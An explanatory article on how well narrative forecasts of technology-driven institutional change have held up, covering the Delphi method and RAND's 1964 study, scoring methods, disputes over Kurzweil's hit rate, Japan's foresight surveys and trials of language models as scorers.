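# How accurate have narrative forecasts of technology-driven institutional change been?

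## What is a narrative forecast of institutional change?

A narrative forecast of institutional change is an account in words of how a lasting social arrangement, such as courts, schools, firms or money, will work differently. Its author usually attaches no probabilities to it. Experts, government panels and popular writers have produced such forecasts since the nineteenth century, and very often they have named a new machine as the cause of the change. A familiar example is the prediction that computers would rid offices of paper. Many of these forecasts gave a date that has now passed, so researchers can compare them with what happened, and some have done so in a scattered literature.

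### Institutions and how they change

*What Are Institutions?* (Hodgson, 2006) defines institutions as "systems of established and prevalent social rules that structure social interactions", which includes language, money, law, table manners and firms. Forecasts rarely concern customs such as table manners, so a slightly narrower definition is enough here. An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and organisations that structures an activity. In the case of the school, for example, the rules cover who must attend and until what age, the roles include pupil, teacher and examiner, and the organisations are the individual schools and the bodies that set the exams. Replacing blackboards with screens would leave the institution the same, but it would change if pupils stopped moving up by age, or if a company took over the teacher's power to pass and fail them.

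In Hodgson's account, technology enlarges the set of rules that people could adopt. Writing made it possible to require signatures on contracts but did not oblige anyone to do so. A forecaster who predicts institutional change from a new technology therefore has to explain why people would adopt the new rules. Hodgson also holds that a widely ignored law is not a rule, so a new statute is weak evidence of institutional change until people follow it.

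Institutional change can be slow and hard to recognise. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, point out that nearly every definition of an institution includes persistence, and they use the British House of Lords as an example. The Labour Party, founded in 1900, wanted to abolish this chamber of hereditary aristocrats but never did. A Liberal government cut the chamber's powers in 1911, a Conservative government added life peers in 1958, and a Labour government eventually removed most of the hereditary members. By the 2000s the Lords had become a significant defender of civil liberties. A forecast in 1900 that the House of Lords would disappear would have been wrong, while a forecast that it would survive would have been right but would have missed the changes in its powers, membership and role.

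### Probability forecasts, scenarios and goals

Several other kinds of statement about the future resemble narrative forecasts, and *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) contains them all. Gordon and Helmer asked panels of experts about the following fifty years. They ran the study at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation in California with close ties to the US Air Force.

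Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) contains both probability forecasts and a narrative forecast. Its panel on war gave a median estimate of 10 per cent for the chance of another major war within ten years. This is a probability forecast because it specifies an event, a period and a number. The chapter "The World of 1984" is a narrative forecast. In it, Gordon and Helmer write in the plain future tense that sophisticated teaching machines "will be in general use" and that automated libraries will help researchers. The only probability they attach to this account is for the absence of a third world war.

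A scenario describes a possible future without asserting that it will happen. For the year 2100, Gordon and Helmer listed scheduled traffic to a lunar colony and control of gravity, and explained that thoughtful people found these developments conceivable but that they themselves were not predicting them. Cuhls, Dönitz and colleagues (2024, *Foresight*) describe a predictive approach that dominated the field from the 1950s to the 1970s and an exploratory one, built on several alternative scenarios, that emerged in the 1960s. An author's verbs are a safer guide to which approach they had in mind than the label they use. Gordon and Helmer defined "forecasting" as mapping out possible futures, rather than "predicting" a single one, but then wrote that teaching machines *will* be in general use.

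A goal presented as a forecast is harder to spot because the wording can be the same. "Every classroom will have a computer by 1990" could be a minister's estimate or a minister's promise. Gordon and Helmer tried to separate the two. Their automation panel rated ten remedies for unemployment on separate scales for effectiveness, desirability and probability, and the average ratings were highly correlated. The panel considered the creation of new types of employment desirable and fairly probable, and laws to protect household and service jobs from automation undesirable and improbable. The ratings can't show whether the correlation arose because governments tend to enact what experts favour or because the experts expected what they hoped for.

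### The four claims

Most narrative forecasts of institutional change combine four claims, whether or not the author separates them. The capability claim is that the technology will work. The adoption claim is that people will use it widely. The institutional claim is that an institution will change in a stated way because of that use. The timing claim is that all this will happen by a stated date.

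The 1964 questionnaires show how easily capability, adoption and institutional claims can be combined. One item for the automation panel was a machine that scores above 150 on a standard IQ test, which is a capability claim. Another was the widespread use of simple teaching machines, an adoption claim that presupposes the capability. A third, the automation of office work to the point of displacing a stated share of the workforce, combined all three kinds of claim. The panel gave one date for each item, so we can't tell from the answer which part of the office item the experts doubted.

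Where the panels did treat the claims separately, their answers differed from one claim to the next. The population panel agreed far more about when birth control would become available than about how far people would accept it. On food, the science panel expected commercially efficient synthetic protein within forty years, but the automation panel did not expect an effective worldwide distribution system until later in the twenty-first century. Gordon and Helmer saw an "ominous gap" between the food the world could produce and the food that would reach everybody.

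A numerical example shows how combining predictions affects the odds. Suppose a legal commentator writes that by 2035 software will decide small money claims and judges will hear only the appeals. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Claim | In the court story | Probability, given the claims above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Software can decide small claims as soundly as a judge | 0.8 | 0.80 |
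| Adoption | Most courts use it for such claims | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Institutional | Its decisions become binding, and judges hear only appeals | 0.4 | 0.19 |
| Timing | All of this happens by 2035 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

Writing C, A, I and T for the four claims, and reading the vertical bar as "given", the rule is

The probability of a story that combines claims C, A, I and T is the probability of C multiplied by the probability of each later claim given the ones before it: P(story) = P(C) × P(A | C) × P(I | C, A) × P(T | C, A, I) = 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.096.

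Each step looks plausible, but the whole story has about one chance in ten. Each probability assumes that the earlier claims came true, so the rule works even if the steps are not independent. The adoption row uses 0.6, the chance that most courts adopt the software if the earlier claims come true. Entering the overall chance of adoption, 0.48, would count the doubt about the software twice.

If the software were certain to work, the probability of the story would rise only from 0.096 to 0.12, so good news about the technology makes the forecast about the court only slightly more likely to come true. Dropping the date from the original story would double its probability to 0.19. A four-step story has an even chance of coming true if each step has a probability of about 0.84.

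The probability of 0.10 applies only to this story. A ministry might abolish hearings for small claims to save money, with no software involved, or judges might keep every case and use the software to draft their rulings. The courts could therefore be very likely to change in *some* way while the forecast change remains unlikely. The multiplication is hard to see in prose because each event is presented as the reason for the next. Psychologists have also found in experiments that added detail can make a story seem more probable.

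### Who produces such forecasts

Time's *The Futurists*, an essay from the early years of professional forecasting, describes a field with few textbooks whose basic method was extrapolating from the past and present. The defence analyst Herman Kahn dramatised alternative situations, which he called "scenario writing", while others built computer models of whole industries or nations. Narrative forecasts come from authors like Kahn, who write for the general public under their own names, and from think tanks. Olaf Helmer, for example, influenced both RAND and the Institute for the Future, which he co-founded in 1968. Management writers also produce narrative forecasts, typically arguing to executives that a new technology will change how organisations are structured.

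Panels of experts supply the largest batches of forecasts. The American company TRW asked 27 of its technologists to predict technical events over the next twenty years, and ended with a list of about 400, each with a date. The Japanese government has run a large national survey of experts on future science and technology, known as a foresight survey, about every five years since 1971, and Germany, Britain, France and South Korea began their own in the 1990s. Most of these panels have used a procedure called Delphi.

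### The Delphi procedure

In a Delphi panel, a group of experts answers the same questionnaire anonymously over several rounds and sees the group's answers between rounds. The method began with a RAND study on atomic bombing, which heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* dates to November 1951. *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) reports that seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to reduce munitions output by a prescribed amount. They answered five questionnaires at roughly weekly intervals, and the experimenters interviewed them after the first and the third. The ratio of the largest estimate to the smallest fell from about 100 to about three. RAND did not release the results for open publication until 1962. Norman Dalkey, who ran the experiment with Helmer, later called the name Delphi "somewhat misleading", since the method has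 little in common with an oracle.

The procedure is designed to reduce three problems with committees listed in *Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967): the influence of whoever talks most, irrelevant talk that obscures useful material, and group pressure to compromise. Anonymity limits the influence of the dominant talker. Controlled feedback, in which the organisers summarise each round and send the summary back, filters out irrelevant talk. A statistical group answer, usually the median, relieves the pressure to compromise because nobody has to agree with it.

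Gordon and Helmer were the first to apply the Delphi method to long-range forecasting. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire, including 35 RAND staff and seven RAND consultants. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart, with an average of 14.5 replies per round.

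1. The organisers asked for inventions and breakthroughs that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. They merged the replies into a list of 49 items.
2. The panel members spread their probabilities for each item over a series of time intervals. From each person's answer the organisers worked out the year by which that person gave the item a 50 per cent chance.
3. The organisers judged that ten items had reached a reasonable consensus, announced it, and invited objections. From the other 39 they picked 17 to pursue, reworded some, and asked anyone far from the majority for reasons.
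4. They sent back the majority view together with the minority's reasons and asked for final estimates.

Other versions add steps. Brown has respondents rate their own competence on each question and criticise one another's reasons before they revise their answers for the last time. In *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, Helmer-Hirschberg (1967) invites anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half to defend or re-evaluate it.

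The results come as a median and two quartiles. To find them, the organisers put the respondents' 50 per cent years in order. The median is the middle one, a quarter of the years fall before the lower quartile, and a quarter fall after the upper quartile. Only the order counts, so the method can absorb an answer of "never", which would make an average impossible. The science panel's median for a direct link between brain and computer that extends human intelligence was 2020, with quartiles of 1990 and never. Two of the panel's items changed over the rounds like this:

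| Item | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical control of hereditary defects | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Widespread use of personality-control drugs | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

The brackets show how much the experts disagreed, not the range within which the event will probably fall. To gauge each expert's own doubt, the organisers also asked for the year by which the event was 90 per cent likely. A bracket could narrow between rounds without the experts persuading one another, because the wording of both items and the membership of the panel also changed. Gordon and Helmer conjectured that sharper wording had narrowed the ranges, but they found the shifts in the medians even harder to explain. Later studies checked how often such medians proved right.

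Gordon and Helmer wrote "The World of 1984" by combining the most significant forecasts of all six panels. The drugs forecast had a median of 1983, and a quarter of the panel had put even odds later than 2000, but Gordon and Helmer wrote that the use of such drugs "will be widespread and widely accepted". They also included automatic decision-making by managers, which had a median of 1979 and an upper quartile of 1997. The narrative omitted these date ranges. A median close to 1984 meant that the panel gave the development roughly even odds of happening by then, and five independent developments with even odds would all happen about 3 per cent of the time. The chance would be higher for related developments, since one can bring on another. But the chapter's sentences about drugs, teaching machines and management contain no "if" or "perhaps", and Gordon and Helmer used "may" instead of "will"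 only for 2100.

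## How can a vague forecast written decades ago be scored?

A retrospective evaluation compares a set of old forecasts with what happened. It usually produces a hit rate, the share of judged forecasts that came true under a stated scoring rule. Different rules can give very different hit rates. For the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, the published figures run from 7 to 86 per cent.

### Choosing the texts and extracting the forecasts

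An evaluator should choose the texts without regard to how their forecasts turned out. Most arguments about long-range forecasting skip this step, according to *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Writers list a few prescient examples or a few bad failures, depending on whether they believe in such forecasting.

One remedy is to use a list that somebody else drew up. When the programmer Dan Luu evaluated well-known futurists in 2022, he took their names from Wikipedia. All of them had poor records, so Luu added some more accurate forecasters from memory and warned that this second group was not an independent sample. Another remedy is to publish the plan in advance. Muehlhauser commissioned a study whose author did this, although the final set of source documents differed slightly from the plan.

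The evaluator then has to break the prose into separate statements, and where the breaks fall affects the score. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong recruited volunteers to rate the book's predictions, and one of them marked the first statement false and the second true. The passage scores 50 per cent if it counts as two forecasts and fails if it counts as one. A reader of Armstrong's results pointed out that an author can also inflate the hit rate by counting four interdependent statements as four hits when they come true and as one miss when they don't.

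Some sentences may not be forecasts. When the consultancy Arb Research scored three science-fiction writers, it gave an "unambiguously right" rating to a passage suggesting that society "may well" use computers to foster creativity. Luu would have left it out, because no outcome could have made it false.

### What "wide access" means

The next step is to decide how to interpret each statement, ideally before looking at the evidence. Muehlhauser gives the example of a 1964 forecast that a "central data storage facility with wide access" for general or specialised information retrieval would be in use between 1971 and 1991. He points out that when this came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

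| Reading | What would satisfy it | When | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for thousands | Librarians and lawyers search databases such as Medline and Lexis over telephone lines | 1970s | Hit |
| Access for millions | French households look up the national telephone directory on Minitel terminals | Late 1980s | Hit |
| Access for billions | People search the internet | 2000s | Miss |
| One central store of general information for everybody | Nothing so far, since the internet is spread over many separate computers | Not yet | Miss |

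The dates are also a problem. They are probably the quartiles of the answers from Gordon and Helmer's science panel. If so, half of the answers fell outside the range, and whoever rewrote it as "will be in use between" presented the panel's disagreement as a firm prediction.

Vagueness does no harm if every reasonable reading of a forecast leads to the same verdict. Here they lead to different verdicts, so the evaluator has to pick one reading or rate the forecast as undecidable. Picking one today is risky, because anyone who knows the internet will tend to see it in the 1964 wording. Armstrong told his volunteers that a prediction had to be useful to someone planning ahead in 1999, not just impressive to someone looking back from 2009. A university librarian deciding in 1964 whether to build more shelves would have cared whether thousands of scholars could search a remote store. By that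 test the forecast was a hit, but only for its claims about capability and adoption, since it contains nothing about how libraries would change.

Forecasts about institutions are especially prone to this problem. Muehlhauser's examples of checkable forecasts are nearly all quantities, such as a 1980 estimate that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. One of the uncheckable examples is a 1983 forecast about the organisation of farming, which was that large corporate farms run by absentee owners would not make up "a significant number of farms" by 2000. The forecaster didn't define "large" or "significant".

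### Evidence and judges

Even a precise forecast needs a source to check it against. A 1967 forecast was that about 232 million Americans would be aged 14 or over in 2000. The evaluators Muehlhauser commissioned found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. Evidence on institutions is often poorer. For example, few statistical agencies record how many of a teacher's decisions are now made by software.

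Judges then rate each statement. Some use only "true" and "false", while others add a rating for partial realisation, when only some elements of the forecast came true. Arb gave two points for a hit, one for an ambiguous case or near miss and none for a miss, and evaluators of Japan's foresight surveys also used three levels. Intermediate ratings preserve information, but someone still has to decide whether a near miss counts towards the hit rate.

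With several judges, the evaluator can check how far they agree. The raw percentage of matching verdicts is misleading when most forecasts fail. Suppose two judges each mark 80 per cent of the statements false, completely at random. They will still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of them. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the judges achieved:

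kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these judges agreed on 84 per cent of the statements, kappa would be (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Disagreement among raters can also reveal which statements are vague. In 2020 Armstrong had 34 volunteers rate 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019 on a five-point scale. They were unanimous on five, mostly about virtual reality, which they rated false. They disagreed most about the statement that computing would be so common that a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue". Volunteers who rated it differently may have known the same facts and differed only about the meaning of "rarely".

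### Seven obstacles

Muehlhauser set out to learn from past forecasting exercises and concluded that they teach little, for seven reasons.

1. Authors often word long-range forecasts too vaguely for anyone to judge.
2. The information needed to check a precise forecast can be private, unreliable or missing.
3. Forecasters rarely put a number on their confidence. At best they write "possibly" or "likely", and people use such words for very different probabilities.
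4. Evaluators usually have no simple rival method to compare the forecasts with, so they can't tell whether the forecasts were hard or easy.
5. Forecasters have had weak or unclear incentives to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check them.
6. Very few studies allow a confident conclusion about what made some forecasts more accurate than others. That would take a randomised trial or a comparably strong design.
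7. Past exercises may differ from the forecasts that people want to make now, in the type of question and in the forecasters' training and methods.

In 2019 Muehlhauser knew of no evaluation of a large, varied set of forecasts made ten or more years ahead that avoided all of these problems. Hit rates from studies with these problems are rough evidence, and a difference of a few points between two of them means little.

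Some forecasters would reply that accuracy was never the main aim. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a report on methods, argues that a forecast succeeds if it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it. That is a reasonable standard for a planning exercise, and it may explain why so few sponsors paid to have their forecasts checked. But it is no easier to apply than a test of accuracy, because the evaluator also has to work out what people would have decided without the forecast.

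### Calibration, the Brier score and baselines

A numerical example illustrates the third and fourth obstacles. Calibration is the match between how confident forecasters were and how often they were right. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 70 per cent probability, about 70 should happen. A forecaster who is right half the time is well calibrated if every forecast had 50 per cent confidence, but badly overconfident if every forecast had 90 per cent.

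The Brier score measures accuracy in a single number. For each forecast, the evaluator takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and squares it. The score is the average of these squares:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. The table uses an invented example in which an old report predicted ten changes to the courts and three of them happened. It compares six ways of assigning probabilities to those predictions.

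| Probabilities given to the ten changes | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 100% for each | 0.70 |
| 90% for each | 0.57 |
| 0% for each, assuming no change | 0.30 |
| 50% for each | 0.25 |
| 30% for each | 0.21 |
| 60% for the three that happened, 20% for the other seven | 0.08 |

The forecaster who gave 30 per cent to everything was perfectly calibrated but had no idea which changes would happen. The last forecaster was less well calibrated, since all of the 60 per cent events happened and none of the 20 per cent ones did, but scored much better at distinguishing the changes that happened from those that didn't. The Brier score also rewards honesty, because if you believe an event has a 30 per cent chance, stating any other figure makes your expected score worse. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

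A baseline is a simple rival method that shows whether a forecast added anything. In the table, a baseline that predicts no change in the courts scores 0.30, which is better than the confident forecasters did. Muehlhauser also suggests extending the existing trend or polling broadly educated people when the forecast is made. Where every question has a fixed set of answers, an evaluator can also compare forecasters with random guessing, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock did in his tournaments for political experts. For example, a random guesser has a one in three chance of correctly predicting whether a state's borders will expand, contract or stay the same.

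Narrative forecasts seldom give probabilities. Their authors wrote "will", and an evaluator who reads that as 100 per cent may be attributing a certainty the author never felt. Muehlhauser mentions a proposal to infer probabilities from an author's wording, but would want more testing before relying on it. Most evaluators therefore report only hit rates, which anyone can raise by making easy predictions.

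### The dispute over Kurzweil's record

The 86 per cent is Kurzweil's own figure. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and three wrong. The 86 per cent combines the first two groups, which make up 127 of the 147.

Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, repeated the figure but described the 147 predictions as those Kurzweil had made "since the 1990's". They were all from one book and for a single year. Both men had a stake in the number. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* points out that their ventures depended on the credibility of Kurzweil's vision, and that the university charged $15,000 for a nine-day executive course.

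Kurzweil reached his total partly by being flexible about dates. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a few years. His example is his $20,000 bet that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires it to be mistaken for a human in conversation. If a computer passed in 2033, he would lose the money but still consider his vision of the future essentially correct.

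He also interpreted the wording of his predictions generously. He predicted that people would commonly have computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery, and rated this correct partly because they carried phones in their pockets and wore iPods pinned to their blouses. He also cited a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He rated the prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboard as correct by counting cameras and music players as portable computers.

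Armstrong split the same book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them. They worked through the statements in a random order and counted a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. Of their 531 ratings, 42 per cent were "true" or "weakly true" (27 and 15 per cent respectively), 46 per cent were "false" or "weakly false", and 11 per cent were "cannot decide". In a second group of volunteers, from a website called Youtopia, only 30 per cent of ratings were "true" or "weakly true", but that group did not work in random order, so its result is less reliable. Armstrong called Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

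Luu scored the list of predictions on Wikipedia that Diamandis had cited. He was the only judge and read each prediction strictly as written, so one with several parts failed if any part failed. Four of the 59 predictions he rated came true (7 per cent). Counting three borderline cases as true raises this to seven of 62 (11 per cent).

| Scorer | Statements | Rule | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147, for 2009 | Own judgement, late arrivals accepted | 86% |
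| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172, for 2009 | "True" or "weakly true" by 2011 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172, for 2009 | "True" or "weakly true" | 30% |
| Luu | 59, for dates from 1985 to 2019 | One judge, every part must be true | 7% |

The effect of the rule is clearest where two scorers judged almost the same statement. Kurzweil had predicted computers ranging in size from rings and pins to credit cards and thin books. He rated this essentially correct, noting that an iPod nano was not much larger than a credit card. Luu rated it false because only the book-sized computers existed. A reader of Armstrong's results suggested that such disputes often arise from ambiguous grammar, since "People use X" can mean that everybody does, most people do, or somebody somewhere does. Kurzweil tended towards the loosest reading and Luu towards stricter ones.

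The rule does not explain the whole gap, because Luu and Armstrong scored different lists. Luu's included many predictions for 2019, which did worse. About 24 per cent of the ratings Armstrong's volunteers gave the 2019 predictions were "true" or "weakly true", compared with 42 per cent for 2009. Luu's list also omitted some predictions, including a successful one from 1990 that a computer would beat the best human at chess by 2000. And he did not look up a few items, such as whether prototypes of personal flying vehicles existed, because the rest of the record was so poor. That was an understandable way to save time, but it let his verdict on some forecasts affect how he treated others.

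Luu in turn criticised how people had read Armstrong's results for 2019. About 12 per cent of the ratings were "true", and some readers took this to mean that 12 per cent of the predictions were true. Luu averaged the ratings for each statement and found that only three of the 105 averages, about 3 per cent, rounded to "true". He is right that a share of ratings is not a share of predictions, especially when some volunteers skipped statements. But averaging pulls statements towards the middle of the scale. His method also counted only 32 statements, about 30 per cent, as "false", although about half of all the ratings were "false". The median rating for each statement would be a fairer summary, because one or two dissenters can't shift it much.

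Of these figures, the 42 per cent is the most informative about the predictions for 2009, because it comes from several independent judges and covers the same predictions as Kurzweil's own count. But it doesn't measure Kurzweil's skill. Armstrong wrote that even 30 per cent was much better than chance, and a reader asked how anyone could calculate the chance rate for such varied statements. Another reader, who bought the book at school when it came out, remembered marking in the margins which predictions seemed right. A few dozen copies annotated like that would provide a proper baseline for comparison.

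### Scoring by language model

Human scoring is slow. Arb's study of the three science-fiction writers took about eight person-weeks, five of them on data collection. In 2025, Jonny Spicer tested whether a language model could extract and rate the predictions in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*. He gave OpenAI's models a newspaper article by Isaac Asimov, one of the three writers, and asked them to list its predictions about technology and score each one two, one or zero on Arb's scale.

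Arb's readers found 14 predictions in the article. The model found ten of these and gave seven of them, half of the original 14, the same score as Arb. With only ten predictions to compare, the true rate of identical scores could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 90 per cent. Spicer had also adjusted his instructions a few times to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, so agreement on a new text might be lower.

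The extraction was less stable than the scoring. GPT-4o found 6 to 17 predictions in the same article on different runs, even with settings adjusted to reduce randomness. A later model, o1, found 12 to 17.

Two of the four predictions the model missed concerned falling fertility and government policies to reduce it. Spicer thinks the model left them out because he had asked only for predictions about technology. The same restriction would remove many of the claims of interest in an evaluation of institutional forecasts.

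Newer models have made the work very cheap. In *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, Karpathy (2025) had GPT-5.1 grade the commenters in 930 discussions from December 2015 on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. This took about an hour and cost about $58. Karpathy did not compare the grades with human ones. The grades also don't amount to a hit rate, because Karpathy asked the model to grade each commenter "considering what happened", but not to list the predictions or define what would make each one true. In Karpathy's *Hall of Fame*, the model praised the top-ranked user for correct forecasts about programming languages, but also for a "good functional-abstraction performance example", which is not a forecast.

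## How often did the forecasts of Delphi panels come true?

Gordon (2016), one of the two organisers of RAND's 1964 study, lists thirteen of its panels' forecasts that were on target in *The Delphi Method*, among them organ transplants, automated translation, X-ray lasers and centralised data banks. He also lists five big misses: fusion power, general immunisation against disease, limited weather control, a crewed landing on Mars, and a world population of less than six billion in 2000. These counts can't be used to calculate a hit rate, because Gordon picked the examples and describes the review as cursory.

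All thirteen hits match items on the science panel's list, which consisted mostly of claims about what would become technically possible. Gordon's short labels also make some of these forecasts easier to satisfy. The panel had forecast "widespread and socially widely accepted use" of drugs that alter personality, but Gordon's entry is "psychotropic drugs", which doctors were already prescribing in 1964. The labels also omit the panel's dates. The panel's median for automated translators was no later than 1975, about two decades before free translation software appeared on the web.

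Gordon and Helmer pointed out that the panel's population forecast was well below a simple extrapolation of past growth. Their scenario for the year 2000 had a population of 5.1 billion, while the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. The experts were right that growth would slow, but they overestimated how much.

### The 1964 forecasts about automation and society

Gordon's list contains nothing about how automation would change society, although the automation panel made several such forecasts. The panel's medians put both the automated lookup of legal information and the automation of enough office work and services to displace 25 per cent of the workforce between 1974 and 1979. American lawyers did have automated lookup by then, but American employment grew through the 1970s instead of shrinking. Gordon and Helmer also expected a universal language to have evolved from automated communication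 by 2000, and the panel expected lawmaking by automated plebiscite between 1990 and 2010, but neither has happened.

Almost everyone on the panel considered unemployment from automation a very serious problem. A third expected social upheavals, but most thought countermeasures would prevent severe disruption. Gordon and Helmer went further than the majority in their own comments. They thought that an automated economy might need only the ablest people to manage it, that earning a living might become a privilege, and that society might have to invent leisure activities for everyone else. They gave no dates, so nobody can strictly prove them wrong, but more than sixty years later most working-age adults in industrial countries still have jobs.

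In 1970, Robert Ament made an early attempt at a review by comparing the 1964 forecasts with those of a 1969 panel. This measured how far expert opinion had moved in five years, but it could show little about accuracy because most of the forecast dates were still in the future.

### Japan's 70 per cent

Japan's foresight surveys come closest to having a verdict on every forecast, which Gordon's list lacks. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports on the first five surveys, which contained 4,320 forecasts, or "topics", each about a sentence long. Yokoo worked at the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy, the government body that has run the surveys since the fifth. Around the end of 2009, twelve expert panels working on the ninth survey rated the old topics as "fully realized", "partially realized" or "not realized".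 They rated about 70 per cent as fully or partially realized.

That figure is widely quoted, usually without the qualification that it includes forecasts that came only partly true. The *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*, by Japan's Institute for Future Engineering, shows how much of the figure these account for, giving the ratings for each survey about twenty years after it took place.

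| Survey | Topics | Responses | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (1971) | 644 | 2,482 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 2nd (1977) | 656 | 1,316 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 3rd (1982) | 800 | 1,727 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 4th (1987) | 1,071 | 2,007 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 5th (1992) | 1,149 | 2,385 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Weighting each survey by its number of topics gives about 18 per cent fully realised and 53 per cent partially realised. The hit rate is therefore 18 per cent if only full realisation counts, 71 per cent if partial realisation also counts, and about 44 per cent if partial realisation counts as half. In hindsight, a reader in 1992 should have given a topic one chance in ten of coming about as written within twenty years.

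Yokoo found that the share of fully realised topics grows in later assessments, but the unrealised share hardly shrinks from about 30 per cent. Some of the unrealised topics may take many decades, and others have become obsolete or pointless.

### What the judges accepted as partial

According to Yokoo, the judges gave a topic a partial rating if some of its elements had come about, or if it had come true from some viewpoints but not others. The second rule made it easy to be generous, and some of the ratings were very generous.

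Yokoo lists thirteen topics from the 1992 survey that the judges considered realised more than five years early, all of them only partially. One was that human efforts, such as the use of natural energy and a reduction in man-made heat, would bring about "a balance in the heat budget of the earth". The respondents expected this in 2016. The judges rated it partially realised at the end of 2009, although the planet was still warming. Another was space tourism around the earth, which by then was limited to a few very rich passengers.

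The judges also differed from one assessment to the next. In 1994 they rated 84 per cent of the second survey's topics as fully or partially realised. *Shaping the Future* (Cuhls 2016) gives 69, 68, 73 and 66 per cent for the first four surveys on the same generous measure. If those figures come from one assessment, they must date from 2004 or later, because nobody judged the fourth survey before then. So the rate for the second survey fell by 16 points, or roughly a hundred topics, over a decade or more while technology advanced. A few systems may have come into use and then disappeared, but a change of judges more plausibly explains most of the drop. It also means that differences of a few points between surveys are uninformative.

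A more careful reassessment, the same institute's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022), covers 1,596 topics: 1,065 from the seventh survey, 384 that appeared only in the sixth, and 147 from the fifth that judges had previously marked unrealised. The institute first looked for evidence such as press releases and news reports. It then sent the topics it couldn't settle this way to a network of experts, and finally had specialists in each field review the verdicts. As before, about 70 per cent of the topics were judged fully or partly realised. The rules allowed a partial rating for a topic with an unclear definition that had come about "to some extent", so a vague forecast was more likely to get some credit than to be marked unrealised.

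Neither the 2009 judges nor Yokoo compared the forecast year with the actual one, because it is often hard to say in which year a gradual development happened. The 70 per cent is therefore a success rate for claims about capability and adoption, ignoring timing. For example, a topic that respondents expected in 1983 and that arrived in 2005 counts as a full success.

### Why the rate of full realisation fell

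The share of forecasts fully realised after twenty years fell from 28 per cent in the first survey to 10 per cent in the fifth. The organisers had also changed the questions, so the drop may not reflect a decline in the experts' skill.

Changes in the mix of topics can't explain much of the fall in the share that came fully true. The institute sorted the topics by stage: explaining a phenomenon, developing a technology, putting it to practical use, and widespread use. Topics about widespread use, which are adoption claims, rose from 19 per cent of the first survey to 27 per cent of the fifth. The institute notes that they are hard to judge because the outcome depends on social conditions, and that judges often settled on "partially realised". Topics about explaining phenomena rose from 1 to 6 per cent. Even if no topic of either kind had ever come fully true, and the others had kept their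 original success rate, the overall figure would have fallen only from 28 to about 23 per cent.

The loss of easy, near-term topics probably mattered more. Respondents expected about 24 per cent of the topics in the first survey to be realized fairly soon, compared with less than 2 per cent in the fifth. Yokoo found that topics with early expected dates generally did better. If all the near-term topics of 1971 had come fully true, they would supply 24 of the first survey's 28 percentage points, enough to explain the entire decline, but their true contribution must be smaller.

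Respondents' importance ratings were a weak guide to whether a topic would be realised. On the surveys' importance index, fully realised topics averaged about 66, partially realised ones 67 and unrealised ones 62.

### Which topics failed, and why

Topics close to daily life, in health, medicine, the life sciences, the environment and safety, had relatively high realisation rates if partial realisations are counted. Information and communications technology did well on full realisation, while transport and energy did badly on both measures. Cost may be part of the reason. The judges often named it as the obstacle in transport, energy, construction and space, and countries replace roads and power stations much more slowly than computers.

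For every unrealised topic, the judges chose from a short list of reasons: technical difficulty, social problems, cost, the arrival of an alternative technology, or low need. Technical difficulty was the most common reason overall, and in medicine they gave it for more than 75 per cent of the failures. Social problems and low need made up a relatively large share of the reasons in the first and second surveys, which had more topics with a social side, such as urban life, leisure and education. Technical difficulty became the main reason as the organisers moved towards pure science and technology.

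This is the closest the Japanese data come to comparing technological with institutional forecasts, and the comparison is indirect. Yokoo gives no separate hit rate for social topics, but the reasons for failure suggest that technology was less often to blame when the forecast was about a social arrangement. The examples in the table below are all from Yokoo.

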